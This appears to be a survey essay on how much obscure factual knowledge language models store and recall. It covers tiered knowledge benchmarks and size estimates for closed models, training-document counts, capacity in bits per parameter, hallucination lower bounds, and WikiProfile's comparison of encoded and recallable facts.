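Across the 93 open models, a tenfold increase in size adds 7 points in tier 1, 14 in tier 2, 28 in tier 3, 30 in tier 4, 22 in tier 5, 8 in tier 6 and 2 in tier 7. The best models score 22% to 28% in tier 7, but these scores don't measure knowledge alone. A model with 360 million parameters scored 18% there, presumably by guessing, and Li found nine questions that were too easy for the tier.

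### Why S-shaped curves add up to a line

Li describes accuracy in each tier as an S-shaped curve:

T_i(N) = L_i / (1 + e^(−k_i · (log N − m_i))).

L_i is the highest accuracy that tier i can reach, k_i sets how steeply accuracy rises, and m_i is the logarithm of the model size at which accuracy reaches half of L_i. As model size increases, accuracy is flat at first because the models are too small to have learned the facts, then climbs steeply, and levels off when few facts are left to learn.

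Harder tiers have their midpoints at larger sizes. As models grow, one tier levels off while the next one starts to climb, so the average of all seven keeps rising at a fairly steady rate. The slope of the average is also the average of the seven slopes:

(7.2 + 14.4 + 27.5 + 29.7 + 22.4 + 7.7 + 2.2) / 7 = 15.9 points.

The choice of reference models largely determines the slope Li measured, 16 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The five open reference models range from 0.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. That is a 2,000-fold increase in four steps, so each model is on average 6.7 times the size of the one before. If each step takes a model through one tier, it adds a seventh of the total score, or 14.3 points. This works out at 17 points per tenfold increase, close to Li's 16. If the reference models had been less evenly spaced, the line would have curved. The slope is therefore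 specific to this benchmark, and a different set of questions could produce a very different one.

### Circular tiers

Defining tiers by what certain models know gives those models an advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94% in tier 6, which consists of questions that it had already answered correctly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 80%, probably because it learned many of the same facts. Li therefore left Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other Gemini 3 models out of the size estimates.

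Tier 6 scores can understate how much other developers' models know. If GPT-5.5 knows a fact that all six reference models missed, the question goes into tier 7 and can't raise GPT-5.5's score in tier 6. A low score in tier 6 may therefore mean that a model knows fewer obscure facts than Gemini does, or that it knows different ones. The effect also appears in tier 5. Kimi K2.5, which defines that tier, scored 92% there and 21% in tier 6, while GLM-5, another large open model, scored 82% and 30%.

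This circularity doesn't explain the whole relationship with size. When Li predicted each open model's score from a line fitted without that model, R² hardly changed, at 0.907. Scores on SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions, also closely followed the logarithm of size in the ten open models for which Li found published results (R² = 0.90).

The choice of models affects how good the fit looks. Li left out open models that refused unusually often or that later training had made worse. In a broader set of 100 open models, a fit on size alone had an R² of 0.815.

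### Refusals that look like ignorance

Refusals distort the comparison between closed models more. In tier 6, GPT-5.5 answered 67.4% of questions correctly and 31% incorrectly, and declined almost none. Claude Opus 4.7 answered only 20.3% correctly and 10% incorrectly, and declined about 70%. Both were right on about two thirds of the questions they attempted, so much of the 47-point gap could come from Opus 4.7 declining questions it would have answered correctly. But Opus 4.7 presumably attempted the questions it was most likely to get right, so its accuracy on those doesn't show that it would match GPT-5.5 if it attempted them all.

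In tier 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 77% of the questions correctly, while its successor, Sonnet 4, answered only 15% correctly because it refused about 85% of them. Their overall scores were 72.6% and 51.1%, which the formula converts to estimated sizes of about 1.1 trillion and 50 billion parameters. This more than twentyfold difference probably has little to do with the models' actual sizes. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

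The same parameters can produce very different scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the formula estimates 181 billion parameters when the model answers directly and 2.2 trillion when it uses thinking (generates intermediate text before its answer).

### How reliable the size estimates are

The first version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. It subtracted a point for each wrong answer, which could make a tier's score negative. The paper said that negative scores were kept, but Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code had raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often, and so flattened the line relating score to model size. A given difference in score then corresponded to a larger difference in size, which greatly increased the estimates for the best models.

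Sturb and LawrenceC restored the negative scores and removed 131 questions that they judged ambiguous or wrong. They then estimated GPT-5.5's size at about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They took the change as evidence that the method is unreliable and did not claim that the new figure was the true size. Li replied that AI agents had produced the first version in about four days and that nobody had reviewed it. Li also listed estimates for GPT-5.5 under other scoring rules and sets of open models, ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

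The revised version does not penalize wrong answers, so scores can no longer be negative. This is simpler, but the estimates still depend on the choice of penalty. A penalty of two points per wrong answer, with negative tier scores again raised to zero, would increase the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.5 to 1.5 trillion and reduce the estimate for GPT-4.1 from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion, because GPT-4.1 guesses far more often.

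Li lists the lack of very large open models as a limitation. The largest are DeepSeek V4 Pro and versions of Kimi K2, so any estimate much above a trillion parameters is an extrapolation from the fitted line, and even the threefold margin is too narrow for it. Li also ran each model only once, and the formula assumes that all developers use broadly similar training data.

Future models could also score higher partly because they have learned the answers from the benchmark itself. Li warned that scores would rise if the questions got into training data, and the questions are public. AIMS's *IKP*, an entry in a Stanford catalogue of benchmarks, lists all 1,400 under an open licence and describes the benchmark as not yet saturated. The published results cover models up to about the middle of 2026.

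### Do newer models know more?

Newer closed models don't always score higher. In tier 6, accuracy fell from 44% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.4, then rose to 67% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 attempted slightly more of the questions than GPT-5, so declining to answer more often can't explain the fall. GPT-5.4 may be a smaller model, or its training data may have covered these facts less well. Claude Opus's accuracy fell from 33% in version 4.6 to 20% in 4.7 and 13% in 4.8, but the share of questions it attempted also fell, from 62% to 20%. Claude Fable 5 then scored 60%.

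For open models of known size, Li could separate the effect of size from that of release date by adding a term to the formula:

A = b_0 + b_1 · log10(N) + b_2 · months.

Here b_2 is the monthly gain in score for models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, b_2 was 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% range from −0.04 to 0.33. Adding the release date increased R² by only 0.003. On average, newer models scored little or no higher than older ones of the same size.

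Li contrasts this with the Densing Law, a claim that the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months. If that held for obscure facts, scores would rise each month by

0.149 · log10(2) / 3.5 = 0.0128,

or 1.28 points, about ten times the measured rate. (The figure 0.149 is the slope for this set of 100 models.) On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions that require reasoning, models of the same size did improve by about 2 points a month. On SimpleQA the rate was only 0.03 points.

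Small models can therefore catch up with larger ones at reasoning without catching up on obscure facts. A model can use one method to solve many equations, but it has to store the founding year of each town separately. The result held when Sturb and LawrenceC controlled for developer and model family, when they excluded the reference models, and under both scoring rules. They add that the Densing Law was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts, so this result doesn't refute it in general.

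The data are consistent with some progress. At 0.33 points a month, the top of Li's range, a model would match one nearly twice its size from a year earlier, compared with about eleven times its size under the Densing Law. When Li left out the six smallest models, the estimate rose to 0.20 points a month and was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. If newer open models also refuse more often, those refusals may hide some gains in knowledge.

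Size is a good guide to accuracy on average, but individual models can do considerably better or worse than others of their size. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, less than half as many as the older DeepSeek V3, but it scored 75% to V3's 69% and nearly doubled V3's accuracy in tier 6.

### The quadrillion-parameter extrapolation today

Kandpal and colleagues extended a straight line fitted to models that were still poor at rare questions. Tier 6 of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* shows how inaccurate this kind of extrapolation can be. Among open models, accuracy on that tier rises by 7.7 points per tenfold increase in parameters, and DeepSeek V3 scored 23%. At that rate, matching GPT-5.5's 67% would take 5.7 tenfold increases from DeepSeek V3's size, or about 340 quadrillion parameters. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion, and even if that is ten times too low, the straight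 line overshoots by a factor of several thousand.

This is probably because most open models are still on the flat lower part of the tier's S-shaped curve. Refusals among the open models may reduce the slope further. The BLOOM models may have been at a similar stage on Kandpal's rare questions. If so, their accuracy would have started to climb faster at larger sizes.

This doesn't directly test Kandpal's prediction. Kandpal's rare questions came from search queries and had few relevant documents in BLOOM's training data, while Li's are hard for a particular set of models. The prediction was also about a larger BLOOM, and later models differ in training data as well as size. Settling the matter would require running current models on the same rare questions and counting the relevant documents in those models' training data. But models with fewer than a quadrillion parameters clearly already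 achieve high accuracy on many obscure facts.

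## Training-data counts, retraining experiments and theory

Popularity scores are a proxy for how often facts appeared in a model's training text. When developers publish that text, researchers can count the appearances directly. They can also vary the counts by deleting documents and retraining the model, or by training on invented facts that each appear a chosen number of times.

### Counting relevant documents

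Kandpal and colleagues ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in DBpedia or Wikidata, over 2.1 terabytes of training text and recorded which documents mention which entities. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

They then ran the same program on each question together with its accepted answers. They used the most common entity among the accepted answers as the answer entity, and the entity in the question that shared the most documents with it as the question entity. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the pair is Dante and Florence, and the relevant document count is the number of documents that mention both. They dropped questions for which the program found no pair and questions with a count of zero, attributing the zeros to linking errors. Some of the zero-count pairs probably did not appear together in any document,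 so the results leave out the most obscure facts.

A document can mention two entities without stating the fact a question asks about. For example, one TriviaQA question asks about the Chrysler Building being the tallest brick building in the world in 1930, but a page may name the building's architect and not mention this. To see how often this happens, the team took 300 TriviaQA questions and read one relevant document for each. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some useful information, so the method's precision is about 60%. A count of ten may therefore include only three or four documents that state the fact.

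Even with this much noise, the counts tracked accuracy closely. BLOOM-176B, the largest BLOOM model, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. At this rate, a training collection with five times as many documents on every subject would raise accuracy by about seven points (10 × log10(5) ≈ 7).

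Collecting different text would probably not help much either. Kandpal's team ranked the TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections, including Wikipedia and several large sets of web pages. The rank correlations between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one is usually rare in the others.

### Rare facts about common entities

Kandpal's team also tried two simpler counts, the number of documents that mention the question entity and the number that mention the answer entity. Across all questions, accuracy rose with both. But for questions where fewer than five documents mentioned both entities, neither count predicted accuracy.

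This suggests that entity popularity predicts accuracy mainly because popular entities appear alongside more of the other entities that questions ask about. Facts about head entities therefore appear in more documents on average, which is enough to produce the usual drop in accuracy from head to tail. But a model is likely to miss rarely mentioned facts about head entities for the same reason it misses tail facts.

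The finding is limited because models got few of these questions right, which left little variation for any count to explain. Counts below five are also unreliable at a precision of 60%.

### Deleting the documents

Questions about rare facts might be harder for some reason other than rarity, although people given the background text did not find them harder. To test whether rarity itself lowers accuracy, Kandpal's team trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They sorted TriviaQA questions into bins by relevant document count (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), took 100 questions from each bin and deleted every relevant document for those questions, about 30% of C4. They then trained a second model from scratch on the remaining text and compared the two models on the selected questions.

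The second model did significantly worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the difference. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall, so a small part of the drop may come from the shorter training rather than the missing documents. The experiment is still good evidence that models answer common questions correctly because of the documents that mention both entities.

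The retraining experiment provides much less evidence about the tail. On questions with few relevant documents, the original and retrained models scored about the same because the original had also done poorly. If a model answers 5% of the questions in a bin correctly, deleting the documents can lower its accuracy by at most five percentage points. The result is consistent with the original model having learned almost nothing from a few documents, but a larger model might have learned from them. The original model might also have stored some of the facts without being able to produce them as answers.

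Deleting all the relevant documents also compares a model trained on many of them with one trained on none. Cutting 1,000 relevant documents to 100 would show more directly how much each additional document contributes.

### Bits per parameter

Invented facts avoid most of these difficulties, because researchers control how often each one appears and a model can't have learned it anywhere else. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, with randomly chosen birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers.

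They measured the content in bits. Specifying one of 300 universities takes log2(300) ≈ 8.2 bits, and a birth date with 67,200 possible values takes about 16. For a whole person, apart from the name, the total is

log2(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits.

The numbers in brackets are the possible pronouns, birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, GPT-2 models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can hold the details of about four million people. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

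*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) also found that capacity is proportional to size, in both one-layer and twelve-layer models. The number of bits per parameter is less certain. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports 0.72, or about 2.2 with embedding parameters (those that represent the vocabulary) included, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate of 3.6.

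Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixtures of experts. An ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge as a mixture of the same total size that used 8.8% of its parameters for each word. This helps explain why total parameters predicted benchmark scores better than the number of parameters used for each word.

### Competition from the rest of the text

The figure of 1 or 2 bits per parameter comes from training text that contained only useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li then filled seven eighths of the text with biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared less than once on average. The useful facts still appeared 100 times each, but the models' capacity for them fell by a factor of 20. When the filler instead described the same 1,000 people repeatedly, this capacity did not fall.

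Web text contains many details that appear only once, such as product serial numbers, so the twentyfold loss may be closer to what happens in real training than the result without filler. Adding a special marker to the start of each useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that adding a source's domain name, such as wikipedia.org, to its text could have a similar effect.

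Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up a quarter of the text or less, but its accuracy rose steadily once their share passed 30%. Training for longer barely helped below the threshold. When the biographies made up 20% of the text, accuracy was still near zero after each one had appeared about 3,000 times. Whether a model learns a fact therefore depends on the fact's share of the training text as well as the number of times it appears.

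Gu's team explain this as a matter of limited capacity. Storing a fact reduces prediction errors in proportion to how often the fact comes up. Below a certain frequency, the same parameters reduce errors more if they capture general patterns in the web text. If a model has capacity M, and its avoidable error on web text falls in proportion to M^(−α), the threshold frequency is

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

In a test with 10,000 biographies of unequal frequency, the measured exponent was 1.15, reasonably close to the 1.28 the theory predicted. At the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are roughly 14 times as rare. Gu's team found a similar pattern on PopQA with three families of open models. Larger models generally reached 60% accuracy on subjects with fewer page views, though the rate of improvement differed between families.

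### Training on fewer facts

If models fail to learn rare facts because each takes up too small a share of the training text, training on fewer of them should help. Gu's team tested this with a 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million biographies. Accuracy was near zero when the training mix included all the biographies. It rose to 37% when the team discarded half of them and repeated the rest more often. When the team kept 62.5%, each biography was still too infrequent, and accuracy was near zero.

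Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, reached a similar conclusion. If the training facts contain more information than a model can hold, the model stores less than its capacity allows, and uneven fact frequencies make this worse. Their method uses the model's prediction errors during training to select text with fewer facts and more even frequencies. With this selection, the smallest GPT-2 model memorized 1.3 times more facts about entities than with standard training, and matched a model ten times its size. The method increases the total number of facts a model learns, but the model cannot learn the facts that selection removes.

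By contrast, *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) argues that uneven fact frequencies can be an advantage. When frequencies were uneven, models learned the common facts first, and their prediction error fell steadily as model size increased. When frequencies were even, the error hardly changed until models reached a critical size, then dropped sharply.

The two results may be compatible, because they measure success differently. Prediction error counts a fact every time it appears, so learning common facts first reduces it quickly, whereas a count of memorized facts weights each fact equally. Benchmarks can similarly weight entities by traffic or equally.

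### Is capacity or exposure the tighter limit?

A rough estimate can indicate whether models simply lack room for tail facts. DBpedia's tail, as *Head-to-Tail* defines it, has 6.6 million entities. Assume that each has 20 facts worth knowing and that a fact takes 15 bits. This is more than the 9 bits that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* allows for a founding year and slightly less than the 16 bits in one of Allen-Zhu and Li's birth dates. The total, leaving out the names, is

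6.6 million × 20 × 15 ≈ 2 billion bits.

The table shows how many parameters this would take at the storage rates that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 appearances of each fact, no filler | 2 | 1 billion |
| 100 appearances, no filler | 1 | 2 billion |
| 100 appearances, seven eighths filler | 0.05 | 40 billion |

These figures are all below the 70 billion parameters of the Llama 3.1 model that answered only 29% of DBpedia tail questions correctly without retrieval. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a much higher estimate for all the facts in Wikidata, about a trillion parameters with 100 passes through the data. The largest open models now exceed that size.

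If a tail fact has ten relevant documents, a third of them state the fact, and training makes one pass through the text, the model sees the fact about three times, compared with at least 100 times in every row of the table. On these assumptions, exposure is the tighter limit for tail facts.

However, the two limits interact. A model's parameters must also capture grammar, reasoning and everything else in the training text, so only part of the capacity is available for facts. Larger models seem to need less exposure. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying memorization, cites several studies in which larger models memorized text after fewer repetitions. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* found that larger models memorize faster even when the data are random.

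If Gu's exponent of 1.15 held for much larger models, learning facts 100 times as rare would take a model about 55 times as large, since 100^(1/1.15) ≈ 55. The exponent comes from small models, so this is only an illustration. But it shows how a larger model could do better on the tail even if the smaller one had enough capacity to store the facts. This may partly explain why accuracy on the harder tiers of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* starts to rise only in large models.

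### A minimum error rate for arbitrary facts

Some facts never appear in a model's training text, and a model with more capacity still can't learn them from that text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to derive a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts (those that follow no pattern, such as birthdays). The rate depends on the share of training examples whose fact appears only once.

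The reasoning comes from a statistical method for estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose 20% of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once. Then about 20% of future sightings will probably be of species not yet on the list. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training set are about people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of future birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays never appeared. If the model answers those questions, it has to guess, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. The resulting errors are therefore on facts the model never saw, while it can in principle remember the facts it saw once.

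Let N be the number of training examples and sr, the singleton rate, be the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration, explained below. If there are 100 million birthday statements and 20 million of them are the only mention of someone's birthday, the bound is

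0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ = 0.180 − δ.

With δ at 0.02, at least 16% of the model's responses would be wrong. Kalai's team also prove that a perfectly calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% in this example, so the bound is close to the best possible. The bound is weaker for small datasets, falling to 7.7% minus δ with a million statements and the same singleton rate.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no false statements and that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai's team expect more errors when these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that the answers are random and independent, which is less true of many tail facts. The bound doesn't apply to answers a model can infer, such as a village's country.

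Another assumption is that subjects come up in questions as often as they do in training. The 20% is therefore an average weighted towards frequently mentioned people, and the rate for obscure people could be much higher. If a third of the questions were about tail entities, and all the birthdays missing from the training text belonged to them, about 60% of the answers about tail entities would be wrong.

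This lower bound on errors applies to any learning method, even one with unlimited memory. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved an earlier version, found no statistical reason for errors on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. But Gu's model failed to learn biographies it had been trained on 3,000 times, so limited capacity can add many errors beyond the bound.

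### Why abstaining escapes the bound

The bound holds only for a model that is reasonably well calibrated, in the sense that δ is small. δ is calculated over the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives those responses, across all questions, and how often they occur in the training distribution. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, tends to keep δ small, because if the total is too high or too low, rescaling those probabilities would improve the predictions.

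A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Suppose that only 10% of the responses in the training distribution admit ignorance. The model gives such responses a probability of 100%, so δ is 0.9 and the bound falls below zero. The bound then allows an error rate of zero, but only because the model no longer imitates its training text. Later training can teach a more useful version of this behaviour, in which the model declines to answer only when it is uncertain. This is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

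The bound therefore sets a minimum wrong-answer rate for a calibrated model, but it doesn't predict how often a chatbot that has learned to abstain will give wrong answers about tail entities.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by varying how many facts appeared only once. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. False statements rose less than once-only facts because miscalibration also rose.

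They then raised δ deliberately in small language models trained on invented biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training reduced false statements by about 40%, while accuracy on questions about specific facts stayed roughly the same. In two GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced false statements by 8% to 10%, but late repetition increased them.

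Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so that it generates them more often and uncertain statements less often. They measured false statements in freely generated text. In a tiered test, each question fixes the subject, so a model can't avoid errors by writing about subjects it gets right more often.

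## Tests that separate stored facts from facts a model can state

Counts of training documents show how many chances a model had to learn a fact, but not whether it learned it. Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile to test whether a model that answers a question wrongly has still stored the fact. They conclude that the strongest models have stored nearly all the facts in the benchmark, including the rare ones, and that most of the remaining errors are failures of recall. There is good evidence that such failures are common, but the measured rate depends on how the benchmark counts success, and the conclusion may not hold for facts much more obscure than those in the benchmark.

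### How WikiProfile works

The benchmark has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts and wrote the questions, using Google Search to check that each question had only one answer. The team dropped a fact if any question about it failed this check.

Each fact links a subject, the entity that comes first in the text, to an object that comes later. One example comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The band is the subject and Paterson is the object. WikiProfile has ten questions about each fact:

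- Two questions supply the text that comes before the object in the article, typically about 100 words. One asks the model to continue the text from "along with bassist". The other replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist's name.
- Two direct questions ask for the object without supplying the text, once in wording close to the article's and once in everyday language.
- Two reverse questions ask for the subject, in this case the band that Paterson formed with the three musicians, again in two wordings.
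- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the direct and reverse questions with a list of possible answers.

Calderon's team tested 13 models, from Gemma 3 with a billion parameters to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, with and without thinking. Each model answered every question eight times, and a model judge marked the answers. The grade for a question is

g = correct / (correct + incorrect).

Partly correct answers and refusals don't count towards the grade. For example, three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four refusals give a grade of 0.75. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5.

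A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two questions that supply the original text. The model always answers these without thinking, which makes it harder to work out an answer it hasn't stored. The model knows a fact if it passes all four plain questions, two direct and two reverse. The team reasons that reproducing a fact in one setting is enough to show that the model stored it, but a model that knows a fact should be able to state it however the question is put.

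### Five profiles of a fact

Combining the two definitions, with and without thinking, gives five profiles. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct questions are about where the band first played, and the reverse questions are about which band first played there.

- **Encoding failure:** the model can't name the club even with the preceding text, and doesn't pass all four plain questions even with thinking.
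- **Recall failure:** it can name the club with the text, but misses at least one plain question with or without thinking.
- **Direct recall:** it can name the club with the text and passes all four plain questions without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** it can name the club with the text, but passes all four plain questions only with thinking, perhaps after generating some text about the band's early years in Manchester.
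- **Inference without encoding:** it can't name the club with the text, but thinking leads it to the answer. It might reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

A fact can count as a recall failure even if the model answers three of the four plain questions correctly. A model that always names the club where Oasis first played, but can't name the band when given the club, has the same profile as one that fails every plain question.

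The table shows the share of facts with each profile for five of the models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 23.1% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 0.8% |
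| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 0.3% |

The strongest models have almost no encoding failures (facts they haven't stored), but they still have recall failures (stored facts they can't state). GPT-5 could state slightly fewer facts than the older GPT-4.1 when GPT-5's thinking was off, but more when it was on.

The encoding rates are high partly because the team chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that the test would also work for small models. The rates of 95% to 98% that they report for the strongest models therefore apply to facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, and are weak evidence of how often models encode facts that appear in only one or two obscure documents.

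### Popular and rare facts

To compare facts by popularity, Calderon's team used page views from February 2023 to June 2025. The head is the 20% of facts from the most viewed pages, and the tail is the 20% from the least viewed. Gemini 3 Pro's results are typical of the strongest models.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Head | Tail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, share of all facts | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
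| Known without thinking, share of encoded facts | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
| Known with or without thinking, share of encoded facts | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all facts that the model could state without thinking, about 84% in the head and 60% in the tail. The facts it could not state in the tail included about 35 percentage points that were encoded and 5.5 that were not. On these definitions, 86% of the failures in the tail were failures of recall.

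Each tier has roughly 430 facts, so chance can't explain a 21-point gap. The recall gap was also much larger than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma 3 models, which had not encoded many of the rare facts.

Calderon and colleagues argue that these results change the usual explanation of tail errors, which is that models failed to learn the facts. If the strongest models have already stored these facts, there may be more to gain from improving how they use them, for example through later training or thinking.

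### How the counting rule affects the gap

It is easier to pass at least one of two questions than all four of four. Suppose a model passes every question with the same probability p, and that passing one question doesn't affect its chance of passing another. The chances that a fact counts as encoded and as known are

encoded = 1 − (1 − p)²

known = p⁴.

At p = 0.9, these are 99% and 66%. The model would seem to have stored almost every fact but to fail to recall a third of them, even though the original text had not helped it.

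The same rule can turn a modest difference between head and tail into a large one. A model that passed 95.9% of questions about head facts and 89.2% of questions about tail facts, with or without the preceding text, would know 84.6% of head facts and 63.3% of tail facts, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. It would encode 99.8% of head facts and 98.8% of tail facts. The gap of about 7 points on single questions would become 21 points in facts known and 1 point in facts encoded.

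In practice, a model's answers to questions about the same fact are correlated. If a model always passed either all four plain questions or none, the rule wouldn't widen the recall gap. The gap on a single plain question is therefore probably between 7 and 21 points.

The best check would be to compare the direct question with the version that adds the original text, since both call for the same answer. Calderon's team report results by popularity tier only under the combined definitions, but some of their other results help narrow down the effect.

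Direct and reverse questions can be scored separately. Of the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%. It passed all four for about 65%, close to the 61% expected if failures in the two directions were unrelated. Requiring both directions rather than only the direct one therefore doubles the share of encoded facts that the model appears unable to state, from 17% to 35%. Across the larger models, 40% to 50% of the facts counted as unknown were missed only on the reverse questions.

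Whether those facts should count as recall failures is debatable. The encoding questions ask only for the object, so passing them doesn't show that the model can get from the object back to the subject. Failure to do so is called the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues reply that the difference disappears in the multiple-choice questions, where nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones and the other four did about equally well on both. They take this as evidence that the models have stored the link in both directions. But a multiple-choice question names the subject among the options, so a model that sees "Oasis" can check where Oasis first played, which requires only the forward link.

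The team ran 104 statistical tests comparing the two wordings and found no significant effect. Neither wording was clearly harder on average, but a model might still pass with one wording for some facts and with the other for different facts.

The team also varied the pass mark. Even when passing required a grade above 0.99, meaning no incorrect answers among those that counted, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, so their success with the original text didn't depend on narrow majorities of correct answers. But raising the pass mark doesn't answer the objection, because the requirement is still one out of two on one side and four out of four on the other.

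The results with thinking are a stronger reply, because they use the same four questions and the same rule. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on encoded tail facts from 63.3% to 83.4%. The model had no access to documents, so it must have recalled the additional answers from its parameters or worked them out from other facts stored there. Much of the shortfall without thinking was therefore not due to missing information.

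### Could the preceding text give the answer away?

A model might also infer an answer from the text without having stored it. To prevent this, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro reject facts that were easy to guess. In an example from its instructions, "South Africa" is a poor choice of object because the text already says that the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg. After further checks, 36% of the candidates remained.

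The filter relied on a model's judgement, and some of what it allowed is fairly easy to guess. The instructions rate "tennis player" as an excellent choice after a text that introduces Liam Broady as a British professional. A model that had never encountered Broady could sometimes get this right by naming a popular sport, whereas the name of a band's bassist is much harder to guess.

The smallest Gemma 3 model passed an encoding question for only 14% of the facts, so the text doesn't usually make the answer obvious, but stronger models are better at inference. A direct check would use articles about events after a model's training ended, since the model could only get those answers right by inferring or guessing.

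Even a lot of successful guessing would not overturn the main result. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode 5.5% of the tail facts. If it had used the text to guess half of the facts it hadn't stored, the true share of missing facts would be 11%, which is still much less than the 37% of encoded tail facts that it didn't know without thinking.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking is useful in mathematics because problems have several steps, but it is less obvious why it should help a model name a club or a bassist. Calderon's team considered three explanations: thinking might make a model's answers more varied, so that at least one is right; it might let the model infer the answer from other facts; or it might help the model recall a fact it has stored.

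Thinking made most of the models trained to use it more consistent, increasing the number of questions they answered correctly nearly every time. More varied answers would have made them less consistent. The Gemma 3 models, which the team only prompted to reason step by step, did become less consistent.

In the models trained to use thinking, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they could not otherwise state, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mainly improves recall. But encoded facts are probably easier in other ways too, and the strongest models left so few facts unencoded (about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro) that their figures for that group are imprecise.

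Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, examined how thinking produces this effect. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Thinking can be turned on or off in these models, so both conditions use the same stored knowledge. The questions were the 1,000 in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions.

The main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a question is correct. Thinking raised it for every model on both question sets, with k up to 100, and sometimes nearly doubled it. The gains at high k are weak evidence of knowledge, and less convincing than the gains for single answers, because repeated guessing also succeeds eventually. A model that picked at random from 100 plausible years would find the right one at least once in 100 attempts 63% of the time.

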